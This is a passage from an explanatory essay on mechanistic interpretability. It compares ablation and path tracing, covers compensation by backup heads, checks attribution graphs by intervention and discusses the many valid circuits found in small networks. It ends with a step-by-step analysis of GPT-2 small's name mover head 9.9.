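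These experiments cover one behaviour in one model, but the logical point is more general. An optimised edit shows what the model would do if a head wrote something new, but it doesn't show what the head wrote before the edit, just as the fact that Billy could have broken the bottle doesn't show that he did.

### How each method goes wrong

Ablation and tracing have different weaknesses, so it helps to compare the mistakes they can lead to.

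| Method | Source of error | Likely mistake | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The replacement puts the network in an unnatural state | Overstating how much the component mattered | Repeat the test with several replacements |
| Ablation | Later components compensate | Concluding that the component did nothing | Read what later components write, and ablate sets |
| Tracing | The units do not match what the network computes | Joining signals that the network never combines | Repeat the trace with different units |
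| Tracing | Error terms carry part of the signal | Treating the visible causes as complete | Report how much of the answer comes from errors |
| Tracing | Nothing reads the signal, or a later component erases it | Counting the component as a producer of the answer | Trace back from the output and include opposing routes |

No method finds every component, but Mueller argues that the redundant components ablation misses may not be a random sample. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss the components that encode the more redundant kinds and give a biased picture of how the model works.

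Ablation and path tracing can disagree without either having failed, because a main head with a full backup helps produce the output even though the output does not depend on it.

### Checking a traced graph by intervention

A researcher can check an attribution graph by suppressing one of its features and seeing whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. This test has to be run in the original model, because the direct connections in the replacement model are correct by construction when attention patterns, normalisation factors and errors are all fixed.

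The result depends heavily on which other components can respond. In a 2025 experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many. Someone who altered only the smaller group without freezing the other patterns might have seen "Sally" again and wrongly rejected the graph.

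Gupta and colleagues' 2026 measurements on Pythia models allow a similar comparison for the last link of a trace, from heads to logits. In the 12B model, the lead fell by only about two thirds of the contribution they removed. When they also froze the heads that compensated most, it fell by slightly more than the full contribution. In the 410M model, the lead did not fall at all when they removed the contribution without freezing any heads.

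A failed prediction is therefore only weak evidence against a trace when every component can respond to the intervention. If the prediction still fails with later components frozen, the graph probably contains a wrong connection or poorly chosen units. Neither experiment gives a general success rate for attribution graphs, because Kamath and colleagues examined particular prompts and Gupta and colleagues tested heads rather than features.

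### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes every test of its output may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each of its circuits with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

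For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two possible algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps should. Both algorithms matched groups of neurons, in a total of 159 ways.

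When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network to compute more functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in just a small final part of it.

Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, so 85 circuits may not be 85 distinct mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

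Examining the unaltered run can rule out some of the alternatives, such as a circuit consisting only of the silent backup in the standby network. Tracing therefore helps to establish which components produced the output. It is less useful for deciding how to describe what those components did, because many different logic-gate labels fitted the same activations in the XOR network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The capped network would be a behaviourally faithful explanation of the standby network, even under every combination of removals, but not an explanatorily faithful one, because B writes 1 in one network and 0 in the other.

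They add that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. Any of the 85 circuits will do for building a smaller model that computes XOR. But a circuit that works only when the rest of the network is switched off may be the wrong one for explaining how the original network reached an answer.

### Head 9.9 through the full sequence

The evidence on name mover 9.9 is enough to show what each test adds. The figures are averages from several papers that used different replacements and sets of sentences, so the claims before the last step are about GPT-2 small's usual behaviour on this task.

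1. **Read what the head copies.** The name movers' attention patterns and copying weights earn the claim that head 9.9 usually carries the right name to the end of the sentence. It does not yet show that the name reaches the answer.

2. **Measure its direct contribution and look for erasure.** Head 9.9 is one of the three heads that raise the right name's lead most, and heads 10.7 and 11.10, which write against that name, cancel only part of the signal. We can now say that head 9.9 helps produce the lead, though its net share is probably smaller than its direct contribution.

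3. **Ablate it alone.** The lead falls by only 0.294 logits on average, so its size depends slightly on head 9.9, given a replacement from a sentence about other people. The right name would usually stay ahead without it.

4. **Insert its output into a corrupted run.** The lead rises by 2.575 logits. This shows that the head's signal can do most of the work when the other name movers lack the right name. Together with the small effect of removing it, this points to redundancy.

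5. **Ablate it together with other heads.** Removing all three name movers and the eight known backups does far more damage than the separate removals combined. The lead therefore depends on a group that includes head 9.9 much more than on head 9.9 alone.

6. **Read what the other heads write after the ablation.** With the three name movers gone, several backups attend more to the right name, and the two opposing heads write less against it. The name movers, as a group, therefore partly preempt the backups. Since the researchers removed all three together, this doesn't show how much head 9.9 suppresses the backups by itself.

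7. **Repeat the tests on one sentence.** Take the sentence about Mary and John. Suppose head 9.9 attends to "Mary", its contribution survives to the final stream, and "Mary" still wins after the head's ablation. We can then say that head 9.9 helped produce the answer in that run, and that the answer did not depend on it, given the replacement used.
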